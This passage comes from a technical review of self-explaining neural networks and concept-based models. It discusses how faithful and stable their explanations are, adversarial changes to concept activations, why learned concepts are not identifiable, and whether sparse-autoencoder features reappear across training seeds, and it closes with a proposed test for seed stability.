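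The mistake may have arisen because this kind of model learns only by comparing the risks of different subjects. Adding a constant to one feature's output doesn't affect those comparisons, but it does change the feature's average absolute contribution, which Alabdallah and colleagues used to rank the features. CoxSE and CoxSENAM have SENN's stability penalty and ranked the features correctly.

Even when the function is known, the correct relevance can be ambiguous. For example, one dataset's function contains the term 3x₀². For the contributions to add up, the relevance of x₀ should be 3x₀, because 3x₀ times x₀ is 3x₀². But the stability penalty pushes the relevance towards the slope, which is 6x₀, so the model has to compromise. Comparing feature rankings is therefore a fairer test than comparing exact scores, since both answers put that dataset's features in the same order.

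GVAR and CoxSE use raw inputs as concepts. Their results are good evidence that SENN's relevance scores can recover real effects when the concepts already have clear meanings. They don't test whether the scores can still recover real effects when the network also has to learn the concepts.

### A planted cue in MNIST

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Gandini and Genoni compared SENN's explanations with those from LIME and Integrated Gradients, on ordinary MNIST and on a version with a planted cue that lets a model get the right answer without recognising the digit. Integrated Gradients gives each pixel a share of the prediction by adding up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. Test accuracy was 98.9% on ordinary MNIST and 34% on the altered version.

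LIME and Integrated Gradients showed that the model relied on the cue. Gandini and Genoni judged both methods more faithful and easier to interpret than SENN, which they found "fails to provide meaningful explanations". Their study was a university course project in 2024–25, and the comparison was mainly qualitative. Its code takes its structure from the 2020 student reimplementation of SENN, so the two disappointing results are not fully independent.

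The test also suits methods that highlight pixels, because a heat map can highlight a cue that is a mark in one place, while a SENN user has to notice what a grid of example images has in common. Huang and colleagues tested a concept-based model more precisely, using green dots on skin lesions and measuring how much of the dot's evidence each group of concepts held. For a SENN, a tester could erase the cue from an image and split the change in the class score between activations and relevance scores, as with the diagonal stroke. If most of the change came from the relevance scores, a user could study every concept's example images carefully and still not find the cue.

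## Testing stability: small input changes, new domains and retraining

An explanation can match the network's computation for one image and still be of little use, because a barely visible change to the image or a second training run may produce a different explanation. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola tested SENN against small input changes but measured only the relevance scores.

### The local stability estimate

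For an input x, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola search a small neighbourhood for the input x′ that maximises a ratio:

L̂(x) = max ‖θ(x) − θ(x′)‖ / ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖

This estimates the constant L in SENN's condition on relevance. A low value means that the relevance scores change little compared with the concepts.

Take the handwritten 7 from the worked example and two slightly altered copies of it:

| | Activations | Relevance for "7" | Change in h | Change in θ | Ratio | Score for "7" |
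|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (0.9, 0.1, 0.6) | (2.0, −1.0, 0.5) | | | | 2.00 |
| Copy A | (0.8, 0.1, 0.6) | (1.9, −1.0, 0.6) | 0.10 | 0.14 | 1.41 | 1.78 |
| Copy B | (1.2, 0.7, 0.6) | (1.9, −1.0, 0.6) | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 1.94 |

The relevance scores change equally in both copies. But in copy B, the curled base goes from almost absent (0.1) to clearly present (0.7), so a user would get a very different description of the same digit. Copy B's ratio is nearly seven times lower than copy A's because the large change in h is in the denominator. If these were the only neighbours, the estimate would be 1.41, and copy B would not affect it.

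The estimate also depends on the scale of the activations. Multiplying every activation by 10 and dividing every relevance score by 10 leaves all predictions and contributions unchanged but makes the ratio 100 times smaller.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola report that SENN did consistently and substantially better on this measure than LIME, SHAP and saliency methods, which score each pixel or feature by the model's gradient. The other methods have no concepts, so their denominator is the change in the raw input. SENN also uses raw features on the tabular datasets, so the ratios there are directly comparable. When SENN learns its concepts, its denominator is the change in those concepts, so its ratio has different units from the other methods' ratios.

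The search for the worst neighbour also differed. SENN allows a gradient search, while the search for the other methods was by trial and error, limited to 40 evaluations for LIME and 200 for the rest. A short search tends to miss the worst case, so the other methods probably looked more stable than they are. SENN's lead on tabular data is therefore convincing.

For data where tiny changes make no sense, such as yes-or-no fields, the stability test compares each example only with its neighbours in the dataset. In the COMPAS dataset, for instance, two people differed only in the field that records whether they are African American. SENN's explanations for them were more consistent with each other when training included the stability penalty.

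### Changing the concepts without changing the prediction

Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash (2019), in *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models*, tested the stability of the concept activations, which the estimate leaves out. They trained a SENN with 12 concepts on MNIST using the original code, then looked for small changes to a digit image that would keep the predicted class but produce concept activations typical of another digit.

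In Zheng and colleagues' main example, an altered 9 still looked like a 9 and the model still classified it as a 9, but it produced activations close to those of a 2. The relevance scores hardly changed. The researchers had expected them to change as if the image were a 2, and they say this needs further study.

The result also suggests that this model classifies images largely through its relevance scores, because the altered 9 and the ordinary 2 have similar activations but get different predictions. This doesn't violate SENN's formal condition, which applies only to images that are close to each other, unlike these two.

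Across the whole test set, Zheng and colleagues measured the distance from each altered image's activations to the closest activations of an image from another class. This distance was typically smaller than the distance between an unaltered image and its nearest neighbour in its own class, so an altered digit would often be mistaken for a different one if judged by its activations alone. They allowed each pixel to change by up to 0.3, which is noticeable if pixel values run from 0 to 1, so the result may not hold for much fainter changes.

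Fixed weights did not solve the problem. Zheng and colleagues also tested PrototypeDL, a model that measures an image's distance to 15 learned prototypes and multiplies the distances by fixed weights. Since θ never changes, its stability estimate is zero, the best possible value, for every image. For nearly all unaltered test images, the prototypes of the correct digit were the closest. After small changes to the images, they were no closer than those of the nearest wrong digit, although the changes were chosen to preserve the predicted class. One altered 2 was closest to a prototype of a 0, so the explanation for classifying it as a 2 was, in effect, its resemblance to a 0.

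BotCL and the Hannover models, which Zheng and colleagues did not test, also have constant weights, so they would get the same perfect score of zero. That score would not be evidence that their concepts are stable.

### Making the encoder more stable

Zheng and colleagues propose two defences. One is adversarial training, which adds altered images of this kind to the training data. *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models* (2022) develops a defence of this type for concept bottleneck models and SENNs. The other is to limit how fast the activations can change with the input:

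‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ L_h‖x − x′‖

*When Interpretability Becomes a Liability* (2026) states that, in concept bottleneck models, changing the concepts by δ therefore requires changing the input by at least δ/L_h. Zheng and colleagues' limit of 0.3 per pixel allows a total change of up to 0.3 × √784 = 8.4 in an MNIST image. L_h would have to be below 0.67/8.4, or about 0.08, to rule out a concept change as large as copy B's 0.67.

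A network could meet such a limit by shrinking all its activations, which wouldn't make the contributions any more stable. The limit is therefore only meaningful if the activations have a fixed scale, such as a standard deviation of 1 over the dataset.

Someone with access to a model's internals could also alter its activations directly. Sinha and Zhang think concept-based models are even more vulnerable to this than to altered inputs, because the concept space is sparser. They describe a defence that smooths this space.

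A model's accuracy under such changes is a separate question. Pepe, D'Antonio and Dimitrov (2025) altered 1,000 MNIST images in *SENNs and Adversarial Robustness*, a student project at Harvard, and measured how often a SENN with five concepts still got the digit right. When they changed pixels by about a tenth of their range, accuracy was 97%, even for the most harmful kind of change. They contrast this with 30% for an ordinary convolutional network in another paper.

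The comparison probably overstates SENN's robustness. A standard test changes the image in the direction that most increases the classification loss. Pepe and colleagues instead targeted SENN's components, mostly through losses such as the reconstruction error, so their changes were aimed less directly at classification. With changes of half the pixel range, some of their combinations still pushed accuracy below 10%, worse than guessing. They also found that changes resembling part of a digit did more harm than unstructured noise. They did not compare explanations, so SENN's concepts could have changed as much as in Zheng and colleagues' tests even when its accuracy held.

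### Consistency within a class and in new domains

Two photographs of alarm clocks differ far more than a digit and its altered copy do, but a user would still expect them to share concepts. Sinha and colleagues measure this overlap by dividing the number of concepts two images of the same class share by the number that occur in either image. If one image has concepts 1, 3, 4 and 7 and the other has 1, 3, 5 and 7, they share three of the five concepts, so the score is 0.6.

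The next table averages their results over the domains in each collection. The digits come from MNIST, from USPS (scanned handwriting) and from SVHN (photographs of house numbers). Office-Home and DomainNet contain images of objects in photographs, clip art and other styles. The original table seems to swap the names of these two collections, so the table here names each one according to the domains listed for it.

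| Model | Digits | Office-Home | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| SENN | 0.72 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| DiSENN | 0.71 | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| BotCL | 0.92 | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| Sinha and colleagues' model | 0.92 | 0.53 | 0.67 |

In a SENN, two object images of the same class share only about a quarter of their concepts. The two models with high scores both have a training loss that makes activations more similar within a class, which is nearly what the score measures. In Sinha and colleagues' model, the loss based on class averages brought the score to its final level. Comparing altered copies of images improved accuracy but not this score.

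A high score also doesn't show that the concepts are useful. Sinha and colleagues used as many concepts as classes, so a model could get a perfect score of 1 with one concept per class that duplicates the prediction. A model in which every concept is always active would get the same score. A fairer test would subtract the overlap between images of different classes.

A model can assign concepts consistently and still misclassify most images, as BotCL did on digits. It scored 0.93 for overlap on MNIST images after training mainly on another digit dataset, but it classified only 17% of those images correctly when that dataset was USPS and 38% when it was SVHN. It evidently gave images of the same digit similar concepts, though these were often the wrong concepts for that digit.

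The table compares accuracy in per cent when a model trains mainly on one dataset and is tested on another.

| Trained mainly on → tested on | Ordinary network | SENN | BotCL | Sinha and colleagues' model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST → USPS | 54 | 43 | 58 | 60 |
| MNIST → SVHN | 16 | 11 | 14 | 23 |
| USPS → MNIST | 74 | 73 | 17 | 81 |
| SVHN → MNIST | 92 | 92 | 38 | 95 |

SENN trained on MNIST does little better than guessing on house numbers, so most of its explanations there would be for wrong predictions. These figures may be unreliable, since SENN and DiSENN have identical accuracies in all six pairings of the digit datasets.

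A user can check whether a concept keeps its meaning in a new domain by comparing its top-activating examples from the old and new domains. Sinha and colleagues did this for five randomly chosen concepts in each of two models. One concept picked out round faces in both artworks and photographs, including those of alarm clocks and rotary telephones. Another picked out aeroplanes but also oddly shaped cars. These examples are encouraging, but nobody counted how often a concept's examples fail to match across domains.

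### Why a second training run can find different concepts

Even if a model's explanations are stable for every image, training it again may produce different concepts. SENN's loss allows this because many sets of concepts give exactly the same predictions.

Let A be any invertible k × k matrix, and define new concepts and relevance scores by

h̃(x) = A h(x) and θ̃(x) = A⁻ᵀ θ(x)

where A⁻ᵀ is the transpose of the inverse of A. Each new concept is a weighted sum of the old ones. The class score stays the same:

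θ̃ᵀh̃ = θᵀA⁻¹A h = θᵀh

The stability penalty compares the gradient of the score with θᵀJ_h. The gradient can't change, because the score is the same for every input. The other term doesn't change either:

θ̃ᵀJ_h̃ = θᵀA⁻¹A J_h = θᵀJ_h

With several classes, the same calculation applies to each one. The decoder can also compensate if its first layer multiplies the concepts by a weight matrix W. Replacing W with WA⁻¹ leaves that layer's output unchanged, so the rebuilt image is identical.

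The new model doesn't need a larger network. SENN's encoder and relevance network for MNIST both end in fully connected layers, whose weights can absorb A and A⁻ᵀ if no other function follows those layers. The two models therefore have the same classification loss, stability penalty and reconstruction loss, and more training data would not help to choose between them.

For a 2 by 2 case, take the diagonal stroke and the curled base from the handwritten 7 and let

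A = [1 1; 1 −1]

where the semicolon separates the rows. The first new concept is the stroke plus the base, and the second is the stroke minus the base. The inverse of A is A/2, so the new relevance scores for "7" are (2.0 − 1.0)/2 = 0.5 and (2.0 + 1.0)/2 = 1.5.

| | Activation | Relevance for "7" | Contribution to "7" | Relevance for "2" | Contribution to "2" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke | 0.9 | 2.0 | 1.80 | −0.5 | −0.45 |
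| Base | 0.1 | −1.0 | −0.10 | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| Total | | | 1.70 | | −0.20 |
| Stroke plus base | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Stroke minus base | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.20 | −1.5 | −1.20 |
| Total | | | 1.70 | | −0.20 |

In the original model, almost all the evidence for "7" comes from the stroke. In the new one, most of it comes from a concept that is high when there is more stroke than base, which is hard to name from example images. Each list describes its own model correctly. The relevance scores can be perfectly stable in both models, so the difference does not come from a flaw in the scores, unlike in the earlier example where relevance swings between duplicate concepts.

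### What sparsity adds

A sparsity penalty can favour one set of concepts over another. For this 7, the absolute activations add up to 1.0 for the original concepts, stroke and base, and to 1.8 for the mixed concepts, so a penalty on this sum would favour the original pair.

But a SENN can lower this penalty just by shrinking its activations and enlarging its relevance scores. Halving the mixed concepts brings their sum down to 0.9, below the original concepts' 1.0, so the mixed concepts then have the lower penalty. The original concepts could shrink too, and the penalty doesn't determine how far either pair shrinks.

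Fixing the scale prevents this. If the stroke and the base vary independently and by the same amount, dividing the mixed concepts by √2 gives them the same standard deviation as the original ones. Their activations then add up to 1.27, so the penalty is again lower for the original pair. Sparse autoencoders fix the scale by constraining the length of their dictionary vectors, but SENN's decoder may have several layers, so normalising the activations is simpler.

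On/off activations are a stronger restriction. A concept that adds the stroke and the base would have an activation of 2 when both are on, which is not allowed. If every combination of on and off values occurs in the data, the only matrices A that keep all activations on/off are those that reorder the concepts. This rules out linear mixing in LCBM and, approximately, in BotCL, but training could still find a different set of on/off concepts that classifies equally well.

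### When can training recover the true concepts?

Even if a few independent factors, such as slant and thickness, generated the images, no method can reliably recover those factors from unlabelled images alone without further assumptions. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) prove this in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*.

Their theorem says that for two or more independent factors z, there are infinitely many reversible functions f for which f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z, although every entry of f(z) depends on every factor. For example, let z₁ and z₂ be independent standard normal variables, as in the prior of DiSENN's β-VAE. Then

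(z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₁ − z₂)/√2

are also independent standard normal variables. If z is (1.0, 0.2), the new values are 0.85 and 0.57. Raising only z₁ to 2.0 changes both of them, to 1.56 and 1.27. Someone could generate the same images from either pair by adjusting the generator, so the images can't show which pair is the true one. The theorem also covers distributions that a rotation would change, such as uniform ones, for which f is more complicated.

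The theorem covers arbitrary data, so a model may still learn separate concepts from real data. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that real data may have structure that leads a particular model to the true factors. A β-VAE's separate spread for each dimension may help it find them. The theorem is also about unlabelled data, while a SENN has task labels. But the labels don't guarantee separate concepts either, because mixing a SENN's concepts with A leaves every prediction unchanged.

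Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models. They used six methods, including β-VAE and FactorVAE, on seven datasets with known factors, with six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds for each. On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variation in how well the models separated the factors. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the remaining 41% came from the seed. A model with a poor setting and a lucky seed often did better than one with a good setting and an unlucky seed.

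They found no reliable way to pick out the good runs without knowing the true factors. Neither reconstruction error nor the KL term was dependable. When settings chosen on one dataset were used on another, they did at least as well as randomly chosen settings only 59% of the time, and only 55% when the measure of success changed too. So someone building a DiSENN can't just train 50 models and keep the one with the lowest loss. For most of the methods, a stronger penalty made the randomly drawn values less correlated but the means μ more correlated. The second effect matters for DiSENN because its example rows start from the means.

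Later work proves that extra assumptions can restore identifiability. *Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity* (2022) considers a network that learns many tasks from the same features, where each task needs only a few of the true ones. Suppose that the learned features are an invertible linear mix L of the true features. If the tasks use sufficiently varied combinations, the solution that uses the fewest features per task has

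L = DP

where P reorders the features and D rescales them. In other words, the features are no longer mixed.

For example, suppose one class uses only the stroke, with weights (2, 0), and another uses only the base, with weights (0, 3). Together they have two nonzero weights. After mixing with A, the weights become (1, 1) and (1.5, −1.5), and all four are nonzero. The classes in the worked example have weights (2.0, −1.0) and (−0.5, 2.5), which give four nonzero weights with or without mixing, so sparsity gives no reason to prefer the stroke and the base over the mixed concepts.

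If classes are treated as tasks, this result gives some theoretical support to models with a few fixed weights per class, such as Q-SENN, but not to SENN's dense relevance scores. It assumes that true features exist and that the learned features are a linear mix of them. Both assumptions are hard to check on photographs.

*Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity Regularization* (2021) reaches the same kind of result for data that change over time. It assumes that each factor depends on only a few earlier factors or is affected by only a few known actions. That could suit video or robotics, but a collection of separate photographs doesn't record earlier states or actions.

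### How often do concepts reappear?

Nobody seems to have published a systematic measurement of whether SENN, BotCL or LCBM learn the same concepts when retrained. Papers on these models sometimes report accuracy for several seeds, but two models can be equally accurate with different concepts. In DDxBasis, the evidence from a green dot was spread over a different set of 12 concepts in each run.

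Sparse autoencoders provide much more evidence. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders on the same layer of a small language model, Pythia 160M. Both had about 33,000 concepts and received the same data in the same order. Only their random starting weights differed. Paulo and Belrose paired the concepts with the Hungarian algorithm, once by their encoder vectors and once by their decoder vectors. They counted a concept as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

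The runs shared only 42% of their concepts, and runs of a larger autoencoder, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. Across nine runs on the small model, about 35% of the concepts in a typical run appeared in none of the others. Larger dictionaries and more active concepts per input reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it.

A concept can be easy to interpret and still appear in only one run. One such concept responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a set of concepts is a useful way to divide up a network's activations, not a complete list of the features it uses.

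Image networks have the same problem. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained dictionaries of 2,000 concepts on DINOv2 and compared four runs. Their stability score is the average cosine similarity between two runs' concepts after the best one-to-one pairing. Two random dictionaries of this size would score about 0.1. The next table also gives R², the share of the variation in the network's activations that the concepts reproduce.

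| Method | Stability | R² (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder with a penalty on the sum of activations | 0.71 | 83.9 |
| TopK autoencoder (keeps only the largest activations) | 0.54 | 89.5 |
| Semi-NMF | 0.93 | 67.4 |
| Convex NMF | 0.93 | 55.5 |
| Relaxed archetypal autoencoder | 0.93 | 89.3 |

The two NMF methods, which are variants of the factorisation that UCBM uses, are stable but reproduce much less of the original activations. The archetypal autoencoder does well on both stability and reconstruction. It requires each dictionary vector to be a weighted average of typical data points, plus a small correction, so a concept can't point in a direction far from the data.

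Some of this stability may come from how the dictionary is initialised. Fel and colleagues reduce the data to 32,000 cluster centres, and in their published pseudocode, each dictionary vector starts at one of these centres. If several runs use the same centres, they begin with the same dictionary. Starting each run from different centres would show how much the constraint itself contributes.

They also tested whether the concepts were correct, using collages of four objects. A strictly archetypal autoencoder detected the objects in DINOv2's activations with 94.8% accuracy, compared with 81.4% for TopK. TopK's result is weaker than it looks because most objects are absent from any given collage. The collages drew on sets of 9 to 20 objects, and with 20 objects, always answering "absent" would be right 80% of the time.

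In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders on GPT-2, an older language model, to study the concepts that don't reappear. About 52% of the concepts reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. Even after ten times more training than usual, about 8% hardly ever reappeared.

Taken together, the unstable concepts covered much the same directions in every run, so they were not simply noise, but each run divided those directions up differently. The matrix A has the same effect on a SENN's concepts. To check this explanation, Gerasimov and colleagues made artificial data from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run, but the concepts they learned for the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter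 of the time.

Unstable concepts matter less to the network than stable ones. Removing them barely affected the reconstruction or GPT-2's prediction of the next word, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable concepts as stable ones. Replacing TopK with a penalty on the sum of activations reduced the share of unstable concepts to 0.3% at a similar level of sparsity, but the reconstruction then explained 83% of the variation instead of 89%. Fel and colleagues found a similar trade-off.

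Stability depends heavily on settings such as the number of concepts active per input. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that about 64% of concepts were stable when 64 were active per input, 56% when 128 were active, and almost none when 256 were active. Six statistics from one run predicted which concepts would be stable with an AUROC of 0.869, compared with 0.610 for activation frequency alone. A builder who can't do many runs could use such statistics to flag concepts that may be unstable.

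Some conclusions can be reliable even when agreement between runs is low. *PhysSAE* (2026) applies sparse autoencoders to networks that solve physics equations, and interprets an average similarity of about 0.35 between runs as a sign of different but equally valid sets of concepts. When the underlying network was retrained, individual concepts did not reappear, but the paper's measure of the concentration of causal effects remained stable.

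### A test for SENN-type models

A builder can adapt these methods to a SENN, BotCL or LCBM. Not all of these models have dictionary vectors to compare, but their activations on the same images are always available.

1. **Seeds.** Train at least five models with the same data and settings but different seeds. To test sensitivity to the data as well, train a few more with 5–10% of the examples removed.
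2. **Similarity.** Run two models on the same held-out images and compute the correlation between each concept in one and each concept in the other. Ignore the sign, because a SENN can reverse a concept's activations and relevance scores together. Leave out concepts that never vary, but report how many there are.
3. **Matching.** Pair the concepts with the Hungarian algorithm on half of the images, and compute the correlations on the other half. Otherwise, lucky pairings will raise the score.
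4. **Score.** Report the average correlation and the share of pairs above 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. An average of 0.5 could mean that half the concepts match perfectly or that all of them match poorly. Compare the contributions of matched concepts too, since these don't depend on sign or scale.
5. **Random baseline.** Repeat the matching with untrained encoders. Two untrained networks may both respond to the amount of ink in a digit, so their agreement can be well above zero.

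*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) uses a similar procedure for dictionary vectors, with a lenient threshold of 0.7. An equal mix of two independent concepts with the same variance has a correlation of 0.71 with each, so "stroke plus base" would count as a match for "stroke" at a threshold of 0.7 but not at 0.9.

Besides setting a minimum score, the random baseline can show which problems a test misses. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights. Very few of the resulting concepts were stable, but automatic descriptions of them could still score well, so testing only whether the concepts sounded meaningful would not have revealed the problem.

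Concepts can also match almost perfectly across seeds merely because every model has learned one concept per class. To check for this, the builder can subtract each class's average activation before computing the correlations. The correlations then measure whether the models agree about differences between images of the same class, such as whether a 7 has a bar across its stem.

If agreement is low, a linear regression that predicts each concept in one model from all the concepts in the other can help to find the cause. In the stroke-and-base example, the regression would fit perfectly even though no single pair of concepts matches well. Such a fit means that the models hold the same information in different mixtures, so fixing the scale of the activations and strengthening sparsity may help. If the regression fits poorly, the models have learned different information about the images, and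 unmixing the concepts won't make them agree.
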